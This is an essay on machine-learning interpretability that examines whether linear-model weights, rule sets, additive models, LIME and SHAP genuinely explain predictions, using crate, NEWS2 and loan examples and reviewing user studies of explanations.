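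The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of attributes. If the programmers divide each of a model's d attributes into k steps, each rule must specify a step for d − 1 attributes and a threshold for the last one, which makes about k^(d−1) rules. With five steps, two attributes need five rules, six need 3,125, and ten need almost two million. The formula for ten attributes needs only ten weights and a cut-off. Kovalerchuk and colleagues acknowledge that the set of rules can be quite large compared with the equation, but they don't calculate how large.

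Addition saves a lot of work in NEWS2. Five of its measurements can each score 0, 1, 2 or 3, consciousness scores 0 or 3, and supplemental oxygen scores 0 or 2, which makes 4⁵ × 2 × 2 = 4,096 combinations. A table listing the right response to each combination would agree perfectly with the score without using any sums. Some entries could be merged, but a nurse would probably still prefer to add seven small numbers.

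### One rule at a time

Kovalerchuk and colleagues answer that nobody has to read or even store all the rules, because the program can generate the one that applies to each new case and show the user only that. For a crate 30 decimetres long that weighs 4 kilograms, the rule would be "if the length is from 30 to under 40 decimetres and the weight is more than 3 kilograms, then the crate is in class 1". To check the whole model in advance, users could pick past cases at random and judge whether each rule made sense.

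This deals with the number of rules, and the packer gets a short explanation in familiar words. However, the explanation doesn't show that length and weight can make up for each other. A packer who sees a threshold of 3 kilograms for one crate and 5 kilograms for another might think the program was inconsistent. The formula shows at once that the second crate has a higher threshold because it is shorter.

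Räz concludes that linear models and decision trees are interpretable in two different ways, and that neither way reduces to the other. Anyone who knows how a linear model responds to a change in one place knows how it responds everywhere. In a decision tree, the prediction in one region gives no information about the prediction in another, so readers have to understand the tree from the top down, beginning with how it divides up the cases. If a tree approximates a linear model in steps, a single rule from that tree gives readers neither the constant effect of each attribute nor a view of the whole division.

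A local rule can be especially unhelpful when many small factors add up. For the patient with a score of 7, it would list a breathing rate from 21 to 24, a saturation of 94% or 95%, a systolic pressure from 91 to 100, a pulse from 91 to 110 and a temperature from 38.1°C to 39°C. A doctor who read this might look for the one finding that mattered, although there isn't one. The total shows more clearly that the patient is in danger because several mild abnormalities have occurred together.

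Sums can also help people find good rules. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about different kinds of model. One is finding the smallest sufficient reason, the fewest attributes whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the other attributes are. For the patient with a score of 7, this reason includes all five abnormal findings, since leaving out any one could let the total fall below 7. But for a patient with six items worth 2 points each, any four guarantee a total of at least 8. A program only has to take the largest contributions first and stop when the rest can no longer change the result.

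Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is easy for linear models with yes-or-no attributes. For a family of diagrams that includes decision trees, it is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large instance quickly. Counting how many of the possible cases would get a positive prediction once some attributes are fixed is instead easy for the diagrams and hard for linear models. Finding the smallest change that would alter a prediction is easy for both kinds of model but not for neural networks.

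These results count against treating rules as the explainable form of a model and sums as the form that needs translating, because which form is more convenient depends on the question. They don't show which model a person would find easier to understand, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

### Additive models and scoring systems

Generalized additive models keep the addition but drop the requirement that each attribute have a constant weight. They have the form

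f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

where α is a constant and each f is a curve that training fits to one attribute. The curve for temperature could be high for both hypothermia and fever, as the points in NEWS2 are. Räz explains that people can still grasp such a model one piece at a time, because changing one attribute has the same effect on the total whatever the values of the others. They can plot each curve separately and compare it with what they know. A doctor who would make nothing of a weight of 0.3 for temperature might recognise at once that a curve was lowest near 37°C.

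Caruana, Lou and colleagues made the best-known case for these models in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using one that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It contained the misleading pattern about asthma, but because it was a sum of separate parts, people could recognise that part and remove it. The example supports sums more strongly than Kovalerchuk and colleagues' argument would suggest, since doctors didn't need the total to have a meaning to judge the contribution of asthma.

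Scoring systems are simpler still. They use a few attributes and small whole numbers, so people can work out the total without a computer. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats both kinds of model as interpretable, but the technical problems it lists as unsolved include finding the best scoring systems and constraining additive models to use fewer attributes. Rudin argues that where the stakes are high, developers should build models like these from the start instead of explaining a black box afterwards.

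The argument depends on such models being accurate enough, and for some kinds of data they are. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a comparison by Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones, and other research that found simple classifiers competitive at credit scoring. It recommends starting with linear models or decision trees and moving on to additive models if necessary. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) write in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that many different methods perform almost identically at predicting whether offenders will commit another crime. In such cases, developers can choose a simple model without giving up accuracy. In image recognition, by contrast, increasingly complex models kept improving the results on ImageNet, a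 large collection of labelled photographs.

Additive models also assume that the effect of one attribute doesn't depend on the value of another. Developers can relax this assumption by adding terms for pairs of attributes, which people can still plot as surfaces. Räz discusses MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines), which can build such terms automatically. MARS can also multiply more than two attributes together, but Räz finds the result much easier to interpret if developers limit it to pairs.

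The Royal College of Physicians had to include an interaction of this kind to make NEWS2 safe for patients with chronic lung disease. On the scale for these patients, an oxygen saturation of 95% scores 0 if the patient is breathing air and 2 if the patient is on extra oxygen, in addition to the 2 points for the oxygen itself. The same reading can be harmless in a patient breathing air and a sign of too much oxygen in a patient being given it, which separate points for saturation and oxygen could not have expressed.

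## Whether a list of weights can be an explanation

A nurse can compare the points in NEWS2 because a committee put all the measurements on one scale. Most linear models have no such scale, but people still rank the importance of attributes by their weights. Doran and colleagues treat this comparison as the way to interpret a regression model. Kovalerchuk and colleagues report that several AutoML systems, which build models automatically, present weights to their users as the interpretation. They reject the underlying claim that a larger weight means a more important attribute, and cite Molnar's textbook as a source of it.

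Molnar is more careful than this suggests. In *Example*, a section of an earlier edition, Molnar predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. Rain, snow or a storm has a weight of about −1,900, which covers the whole difference between good and bad weather. Temperature has a weight of only 111, but that is for each degree Celsius, so a day 20 degrees warmer gains about 2,200 rentals. The weight for each day since the start of 2011 is 4.93, which adds up to about 3,600 rentals over the two years of data. Molnar warns readers about these differences of scale in the next section, *Visual Interpretation*.

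Molnar measures a feature's importance by the size of its t-statistic, which is the weight divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). The size is 15.7 for temperature and 8.5 for bad weather, the reverse of their order by raw weight. The t-statistic doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on the amount of data. With four times as many similar days, both figures would roughly double while the weights stayed about the same. The t-statistic measures how confident a statistician can be that a weight isn't zero, so a tiny effect can have a large t-statistic with enough data.

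### Decimetres and metres

In the crate formula, length in decimetres has a weight of 0.2 and mass in kilograms a weight of 1. A programmer who preferred metres would write

2 × length in metres + mass in kilograms > 9

Both versions give a score of 10 to the crate that is 30 decimetres long and has a mass of 4 kilograms, and they agree about every other crate. But mass has the larger weight in the first version, and length does in the second. Kovalerchuk and colleagues use this change of units as their main evidence that weights give only a quasi-explanation.

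It is good evidence against the ranking, but not against the weights. A fifth of a point per decimetre is the same effect as two points per metre. The University of Melbourne's *Rescaling explanatory variables in linear regression* similarly converts a coefficient of −0.023 per year of age into −0.23 per decade. The ranking goes wrong because it compares the effect of one decimetre, or one metre, with the effect of one kilogram, and nothing about crates makes either comparison the right one.

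Multiplying each weight by the crate's own measurement removes the dependence on units. Length then contributes 6 points and mass 4 in both versions, but *Explaining Linear Models* (2024) points out that these products still depend on where a scale starts. Suppose the firm records how far each crate's length exceeds 20 decimetres, the shortest length it uses. The cut-off falls to 5 and every crate stays in its class, but length now contributes only 2 points to the same crate's score. A rejected loan applicant could likewise receive two different explanations of the same decision.

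The remedy is to explain the difference between two cases. The first crate gains 1 point from its length and 0.5 from its mass compared with a crate that is 25 decimetres long and weighs 3.5 kilograms. These contributions are the same whatever units or starting points are used. But someone has to choose the comparison, and the choice changes the contributions. The first crate gains 0.2 points from its length and 2 from its mass compared with a crate that is 29 decimetres long and weighs 2 kilograms.

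### Standardising the attributes

The usual reply to the problem of units is to standardise the attributes. The statistician measures each one in standard deviations, which describe how much it typically varies in the sample. This is equivalent to multiplying each weight by the attribute's standard deviation:

standardised weight = weight × standard deviation

The epidemiologists Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui objected to this practice in *The Fallacy of Employing Standardized Regression Coefficients and Correlations as Measures of Effect* (1986). A standardised weight depends on both an attribute's effect and how much the attribute varies in the group studied. Suppose the standard deviations at one warehouse are 10 decimetres for length and 1 kilogram for mass, and the standardised weights are 2 for length and 1 for mass. At a second warehouse the standard deviations are 2 decimetres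 and 3 kilograms, so the standardised weights are 0.4 and 3. The formula is the same at both warehouses, and an extra decimetre adds the same amount to the score. At a third warehouse where every crate had the same length, length would appear not to matter.

Spread does matter for some questions. If the manager of the first warehouse asks why its crates' scores differ so much, the answer is mainly that their lengths vary. But a packer who asks how making a crate longer would change its score needs the original weight.

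### Units set by an expert

Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest that a domain expert should choose "insensitivity units", which seem to be the smallest differences worth noticing in each attribute. They use these units to measure the steps in the staircase of rules that replaces a linear model. In their example, one step is 10 metres long and 50 kilograms high. If the expert's units are 2 metres and 5 kilograms, the step is 5 units long and 10 units high, so the model is more sensitive to length. If the mass unit is 25 kilograms instead, the step is still 5 units long but only 2 units high, so the model is more sensitive to mass.

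The calculation doesn't need the staircase. A step of these proportions means that 10 metres has the same effect as 50 kilograms, so the weight per metre is five times the weight per kilogram. Multiplying each weight by the expert's unit gives 5 × 2 = 10 for length in both cases, while mass gets 1 × 5 = 5 in the first case and 1 × 25 = 25 in the second. The proposal therefore standardises the weights using the expert's units instead of the sample's standard deviations.

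That is an improvement, because the ranking no longer changes when the firm studies a different warehouse, and the units mean something to a packer. But experts may disagree about the units, and may need different ones for different purposes. The proposal also weakens two of Kovalerchuk and colleagues' own claims. They say that converting a model to rules removes confusion about units, but they also need the expert's units to rank attributes from the rules. They also say that the weights of unlike attributes can't rank them meaningfully, but the weights can do so if the expert's units make weights on length and mass comparable.

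### When a common unit isn't enough

Kovalerchuk and colleagues think weights can express importance properly when all the attributes measure the same thing, such as lengths in metres. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives a well-known counterexample from brain research. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain process originates, while someone building a device to help a paralysed patient communicate only needs to extract the signal accurately. Weights that are ideal for extracting the signal can mislead the surgeon about where it originates.

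Suppose two sensors on the scalp both record voltages. The first picks up a brain signal s and a disturbance d, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

A linear model can recover the signal perfectly by subtraction, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Its weights are (1, −1), so the two sensors look equally important. But if s and d are independent, the second sensor carries no information about the signal by itself. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in the first sensor.

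The same thing happens at a warehouse that weighs each crate on its pallet and also weighs the pallet alone. If the combined reading is 14 kilograms and the pallet reading is 10, the crate weighs 4. The formula gives the pallet reading a weight of −1, equal in size to the weight on the combined reading, although heavy pallets are no more likely than light ones to carry heavy crates. The list of weights explains the calculation well to a packer, who knows from using scales why the formula subtracts the pallet reading. But a stranger who read the list as a ranking would conclude that the pallet reading alone helps predict the crate's weight.

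Haufe and colleagues correct the reading by converting the weights into a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal shows up in each measurement. For a single signal the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the measurements, and Var(ŝ) is the variance of the model's output. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this table by the weights gives

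2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for the first sensor

1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 for the second

The output's variance is also 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first sensor only. The result holds even if the variances are unequal, as long as s and d are independent.

A programmer needs the weights, which describe what the program does, while the surgeon needs the pattern, which describes where the signal appears in the data. The pattern doesn't replace the weights, because a technician who used (1, 0) as a formula would read the signal from the first sensor alone and include all of the disturbance.

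Suppressors can even receive the largest weight. Haufe and colleagues give an example with two classes in which the second measurement has the same average in both, yet the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In tests on partly simulated recordings from the surface of the brain, some conditions produced no misleading weights, and measurements without signal rarely had high weights.

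### Suppressors in later explanation methods

Researchers have since found the same problem in feature attribution methods, which give each attribute a share of the credit for one prediction. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses popular methods on a two-attribute problem like the one above and finds that most of them credit the suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains that several methods designed for neural networks cannot avoid this, because their scores reduce to the weights when the model is linear.

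Whether this is a mistake depends on what "important" means. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates an attribute's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the outcome. The pallet influences the model but has no statistical relation to the outcome. The paper argues that researchers should call an attribute important only if it has a genuine statistical relation to the outcome, and that this definition lets them build test data in which they know which attributes are important.

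*cc-Shapley* (2026) shows that looking at attributes one by one can miss information that they carry only together. For example, a staircase light with a switch at each end is on when the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, neither position alone gives any clue about the light, but the two together determine it. Under a definition that required each attribute to be informative by itself, both switches would be unimportant.

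The pallet's weight also becomes informative once the combined reading is known. Among crates whose combined reading is 14 kilograms, a heavier pallet means a lighter crate. Statisticians call the combined reading a collider because both the crate and the pallet affect it. Fixing a collider's value creates an association between its causes. *cc-Shapley* treats suppression and this "collider bias" as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

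Crediting a suppressor does the most harm when people act on the explanation. *Feature salience* (2026) warns that this leads to false discoveries in science and to advice that applicants can't usefully follow. Such credit also makes shortcuts harder to find, because when an explanation highlights a watermark in a photograph, the network may be using the watermark as a shortcut or cancelling it out as noise. The paper also reports that these explanations depend more on how conspicuous a feature is than on how much it reveals about the task.

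*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends Haufe and colleagues' remedy to more complex models. The method starts with a linear approximation of the model near one case, then converts the approximation's weights into a pattern. This gives suppressors less credit, but the result then describes the data as well as the model.

### Different weights, similar predictions

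Even a correct reading of the weights may depend on an accident of training. Suppose the firm records each crate's length twice, once at packing and once at loading, and the two figures always agree. The program could weight the first figure 0.2 and the second 0, weight both 0.1, or weight the first 1 and the second −0.8. All three versions give every crate the same score, so no test of their predictions could show which list was right. Real attributes are rarely exact copies, but many are similar enough that small changes in the data can change the weights a lot.

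In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that the exact weights can matter little. He standardised the attributes and weighted them equally, using knowledge of the field only to decide whether each should count for or against. These models often predicted new cases about as well as models with fitted weights, and sometimes better.

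A small calculation helps explain this. Take two standardised attributes whose correlation with each other is r. One model gives the first attribute twice the weight of the second, and the other weights them equally. The correlation between the two models' scores is

3(1 + r) / √((5 + 4r)(2 + 2r))

The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.95 if the attributes are uncorrelated and 0.98 if the attributes have a correlation of 0.5. Judging by the first model's weights, one attribute would seem twice as important as the other, but the two models would rank most cases in nearly the same order.

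The statistician Leo Breiman described a broader version of the problem in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). With 30 attributes, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear model, and many of the resulting models may fit almost equally well. Each leads to a different conclusion about which attributes matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

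Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a reply in *All Models Are Wrong, but Many Are Useful* (2019). They measure how much each accurate model of a given kind relies on an attribute and report the lowest and highest values. If even the lowest value is high, every accurate model of that kind needs the attribute. If the values range from zero to high, one model's weight on the attribute shows what that model does but gives little reason to think the attribute is needed for prediction. The weight in the lender's own model still matters to a rejected applicant, though, because that model made the decision.

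### LIME

Developers also use lists of weights to explain models that aren't linear. LIME does this by fitting a small linear model near a single case. As *LIME*, a chapter in the third edition of Molnar's textbook, describes, the program makes many altered versions of the case and records the black box's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, giving more influence to versions that are closer to the original, and usually keeps only a few attributes. In symbols, it looks for

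g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, g is a simple model, L measures how badly g imitates f, π defines how much nearby versions count and Ω penalises complexity.

One example in the chapter is a YouTube comment that asks people to visit a channel. The black box gives it a 99% chance of being spam. When LIME removes words at random, the chance falls to 17% whenever "channel!" is missing, so LIME gives that word a weight of 6.18 and words such as "visit" no weight. The explanation is short, and anyone who reads comments can understand it.

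For tables of measurements, LIME's result depends heavily on what counts as near. Its Python version sets the width of the neighbourhood at 0.75 times the square root of the number of attributes, and there is no good method for choosing a better width. In one of the chapter's examples, changing the width makes the same attribute appear to raise the prediction, lower it or have no effect. Measuring distance also brings back the problem of units, because it requires a rule for how many kilograms count as the same distance as a decimetre. LIME standardises the attributes first, so that rule depends on how widely each attribute varies in the sample.

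Repeating LIME's random sampling can give a different explanation of the same prediction, and two very similar cases can receive very different explanations. Many of the altered cases look unlike real data, so a dishonest developer can write a program that detects them and treats them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The chapter recommends trying several widths and using LIME only with great care.

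### SHAP

SHAP shares out the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. It uses a method that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a payout among players. The lecture slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation)* define an attribute's share as its average contribution over every order in which the attributes could become known:

φⱼ = (1 / p!) × Σ [f(S and j) − f(S)]

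Here p is the number of attributes, the sum covers all p! orders, and S contains the attributes that come before j in a given order. The value f(S) is the average prediction when only the attributes in S are known, with typical values filling in for the rest.

For a linear model, when the program fills in the missing values independently, the formula simplifies to

φⱼ = wⱼ × (value of attribute j − its average)

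If the average crate is 25 decimetres long and weighs 3.5 kilograms, the crate that scores 10 gets 1 point for length and 0.5 for mass. This is the comparison that solved the problem of units, with the average crate as the other case, but it doesn't solve the problem of suppressors. If the average combined reading is 12.5 kilograms and the average pallet weighs 9, a crate with a combined reading of 14 and a pallet reading of 10 gets +1.5 for the combined reading and −1 for the pallet.

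The shares always add up to the difference they explain, which makes them easy to put into words. In *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, Honegger (2018) gives the example of a house whose size raised its price by 50,000 and whose location raised it by 30,000. But such a list can't show how attributes work together. Take the short rule "at least 30 decimetres and at least 4 kilograms", and suppose half of all crates meet each condition, independently of the other. A quarter then meet both, so a crate in class 1 has a difference of 0.75 to share out. Length and mass get 0.375 each, but these numbers don't show that a crate must meet both conditions to be in class 1.

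### Impossibility results and replies

Honegger notes that different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Calculating SHAP scores exactly may not settle these disagreements. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) describes cases in which even exact scores mislead, giving an attribute with no influence on a prediction more credit than the one with the most influence.

A price list can illustrate this. A courier charges €2 for any small crate. A large crate costs €5 by road and €1 by sea. If all four combinations are equally common, the average price is €2.50. For a small crate sent by sea, the calculation is:

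| Order in which the facts become known | Change due to size | Change due to route |
|---|---|---|
| Size, then route | −€0.50 | €0 |
| Route, then size | +€0.50 | −€1.00 |
| Average | €0 | −€0.50 |

SHAP assigns all the credit to the route and none to size, although the courier charges €2 for every small crate by either route. The arithmetic is correct, because someone who learned only that the crate was going by sea would expect a lower price. But a customer who asked why the price was €2 would get the wrong reason. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps Shapley's method of division but changes the quantity divided among the attributes, which avoids the known cases of this kind.

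Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It covers methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and which explain a sum of models by adding up the models' explanations. For sufficiently flexible models, these methods can do no better than guessing at some simple questions, such as whether a small increase in an attribute would raise the prediction. If a model has only one attribute, for example, that attribute must receive the whole difference whether the model's curve is rising or falling at that point, so its share can't be used to tell which.

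The theorem doesn't apply to purely linear models, which can't bend in this way. For other models, the reply is that someone who wants to know what a small increase in an input would do can enter the higher value and look at the new prediction.

*Explaining models* (2025) is more favourable to simple approximations. It considers a person who can't understand the true model and has to act on a simpler one. If this person wants the best results on average, an approximation fitted by ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, is as good as understanding the true model. If the person wants to guard against the worst case, a simpler model is no better than having no explanation. A list of weights may therefore be enough for a lender who makes thousands of small loans, but not for a doctor when a single error could be disastrous.

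### A case where the largest weights do matter most

For models with yes-or-no attributes, Barceló and colleagues proved that weights rank the attributes correctly for two kinds of question. They define an attribute's importance in a given case as its weight if the answer is yes, and as minus its weight if the answer is no. Suppose a lender refuses any applicant with a total of 4 or more:

| Attribute | Weight | Applicant | Importance for the refusal |
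|---|---|---|---|
| Has missed a payment | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Has a guarantor | −4 | No | 4 |
| Started a new job this year | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Rents a home | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The total is 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. A program can find the fewest changes that would reverse the refusal by starting with the most important attribute. Without the missed payment, the total would be 4, which is still a refusal. Adding a guarantor as well would bring it to 0, so two changes are enough. The same order gives the smallest sufficient reason, because an applicant with a missed payment and no guarantor scores at least 5 whatever the other answers are.

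This works because each attribute can only change from no to yes, so there is no unit to choose. The weights rank attributes less well when one is a length and another a mass, because the size of each change then matters.

For neural networks, finding the fewest changes is NP-complete, and finding the smallest sufficient reason belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder. Even checking whether a given set of facts is sufficient is hard for a network, though it is easy for a linear model. Counting exactly how many cases would get a positive prediction is as hard for linear models as for networks. But a program can approximate the count efficiently for a linear model, and under standard assumptions it can't for a network.

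These are worst-case results about computers, but they support the reputation of linear models. A lender with a linear model can give each applicant a correct and minimal reason without relying on an approximation such as LIME. A minimal reason may still be long if many small weights contribute. In *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel study reasons that make the prediction very likely instead of certain. For example, a model might need at least 50 yeses out of 100 equally weighted answers to make a positive prediction. In a case with 100 yeses, any 50 of them guarantee that prediction. But if the remaining answers are treated as equally likely to be yes or no, 20 yeses are enough to make it about 99% certain.

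### What a weight does tell

A weight gives the change in a linear model's output when one attribute rises by one unit and the others stay the same. It gives this change exactly for every case, which LIME and SHAP cannot do for a neural network. Difficulties arise when people forget the unit or forget that the other attributes must stay the same.

The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, illustrates the condition with a model of wages. The weight on age is negative, so among people with the same education and experience, the model predicts lower pay for those who are older. Older workers don't necessarily earn less overall, because people usually gain experience as they age, and the model gives experience a positive weight. Plotting wages against age alone would combine the two effects.

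A packer who wants to move the 30-decimetre, 4-kilogram crate out of class 1 faces a similar condition. Shortening it by 4 decimetres would by itself lower its score from 10 to 9.2, which leaves it in class 1. But a shorter crate also contains less wood, and if it is 0.3 kilograms lighter, the score falls to 8.9 and the crate moves to class 2. The list of weights is enough to work this out once the packer knows how much the removed wood weighs. The firm would have to ship some shorter crates to find out whether they break less often.

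## What experiments with users show

To move a crate out of class 1, a packer has to read the model's weights correctly and remember that a shorter crate is also lighter. Experimenters have tested whether people can reason this way from weights and similar explanations. Some have also tested whether explanations improve people's decisions, which is different from making people more willing to accept a model or making them feel they understand it.

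### Apartment prices with visible weights

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people, most of whom used a linear model to help them estimate apartment prices. The model used either two attributes, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as 350,000 dollars per bathroom and 1,000 dollars per square foot, while others saw only the prediction. With one exception, every group saw the same rounded predictions, so any differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

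In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment, the people who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two weights guessed best, so a short list of weights passes the test of forward simulation, but people who saw all eight weights guessed worse than people who saw none.

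People who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-attribute black box. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was unreasonably high. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though the weight that caused it was on their screens. A second experiment, with prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

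In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they met the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guessed 800,000 dollars, saw a prediction of 1.2 million and settled on 1 million would score 0.5. Again, people with the two visible weights followed the model no more than people with the eight-attribute black box. But this time, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the model's mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that committing to an estimate first made them look at the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they warned some people that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Seeing the weights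 made people who weren't warned worse at correcting the mistake, but made no significant difference to those who were, which fits the suspicion.

The researchers had used the same weights to find the mistake. They saw from the large weight on bathrooms that the model would overprice apartments with too many of them, so they chose such apartments as test cases. The weights that distracted people estimating prices were therefore useful to people looking for a flaw.

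Unfamiliar vocabulary can't account for the difference, because everyone knows what a bathroom is, and the total was in dollars, so the sum had a meaning in the domain. However, the experiments didn't include estate agents, who might have noticed the third bathroom at once. They also compared visible weights only with hidden ones, so no participant saw a reason from the domain, such as that buyers will pay little for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment.

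### Trees and sums without a domain

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared three kinds of model on invented data. The attributes were named only by letters, so nobody could use domain knowledge. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, and then said what each model would predict if one input changed. For the logistic regression, a worksheet told people to multiply each input by its weight, add the results and convert the total into a probability. The table gives the results for the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had made a full effort.

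| Model | Ran it correctly | Answered the what-if question correctly | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% on each question and about 25% on both. The tree was clearly the easiest to use, as Kovalerchuk and colleagues would expect, but not for the reason they give. Letters have no meaning in any domain, so the sum could not have been more foreign than the tree. It simply took more arithmetic. The worksheet even made people calculate

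1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total))

and check whether the result was greater than 0.5, when they only needed to check whether the total was positive. A simpler worksheet might have narrowed the gap.

Slack and colleagues cite six studies by Lage, Doshi-Velez, Kim and others, with 900 participants in all. People took longer to use more complicated sets of rules, but the researchers found no significant effect on accuracy. The rules that would replace a linear model that has many attributes could therefore be slow to use, even if people made few mistakes with them.

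### Data scientists and their own tools

Kovalerchuk and colleagues accept that an explanation in machine learning terms can be deep for a computer scientist. If so, data scientists should get the most from charts of SHAP scores and of the curves in additive models. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists census data on people's incomes and one of these two kinds of chart. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, so the model's predictions jumped at 38.

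On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, and only four of them noticed the problem with age. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. At most 5.6% could accurately say what the score on any one chart meant, and about half misunderstood it completely. Some saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the attribute names so that the least important ones appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable and were about as willing to deploy the model.

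So an explanation can use the terms of its readers' own field and still leave most of them mistaken about what it means. But people with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. People also read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP charts. This is some evidence for Räz's view that people can grasp such a model one curve at a time, though it isn't conclusive because the two sets of charts described different models. The exercise was also short, and data scientists might find more problems in data they had worked with for months.

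### The feeling of understanding

The data scientists' confidence resembles what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they understand things such as tides until they have to explain them. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who used SHAP scores. Their program showed a table of loan requests with each one's predicted risk of default. It coloured each attribute, such as education or number of dependants, red or blue according to whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

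The researchers asked 107 online workers to rate their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.33 after the workers had seen only the predictions and 4.75 after they had explored the colours. The workers then wrote down how they thought the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict and saw their results. Their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they saw any explanation. On average, they answered 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A supervised group of 40 people answered slightly more correctly, 2.85 on average, and their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.73.

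Part of the fall in ratings may have been disappointment at a poor score. But in the supervised group, ratings dropped significantly as soon as people tried to write their explanations, before they took the test. The experiment shows that people's own ratings are a poor way to find out whether the colours taught them anything. Nobody took the test without having seen the colours, so the experiment can't answer that question itself.

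People may find an explanation more satisfying when it includes irrelevant information from another field. In 2008 Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the good explanations as giving a mechanism and the bad ones as only restating the finding. Half of each kind also included irrelevant information about the brain. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that this information made bad explanations, but not good ones, more satisfying to people who knew no neuroscience and to students in an introductory neuroscience course. Later work by Weisberg and others found that neither length nor jargon accounted for the appeal.

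Kovalerchuk and colleagues object to foreign terms because they have no meaning for the user, but Weisberg's experiments suggest that such terms make an empty explanation attractive. Familiar terms may have the same effect. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that include an empty label for the phenomenon. For example, a packer told that a crate broke from "transit stress" has a term from the domain but no reason. None of this work involved a predictive model, and satisfaction ratings can't show whether people would have acted differently.

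### Doctors' acceptance and doctors' decisions

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with heart specialists and other staff who had seen SHAP charts. Many liked the charts and thought they agreed with clinical experience. One clinician was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood test for heart strain, at the top because "that matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Several found the labels and units confusing until someone briefly explained them.

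These interviews are evidence against the claim that a ranking of unlike attributes means nothing to a doctor. They also show how easily a model could count as explained in Kovalerchuk and colleagues' sense. A chart with NT-proBNP at the top would match a cardiologist's expectations even if the model misinterpreted the test result for a particular patient.

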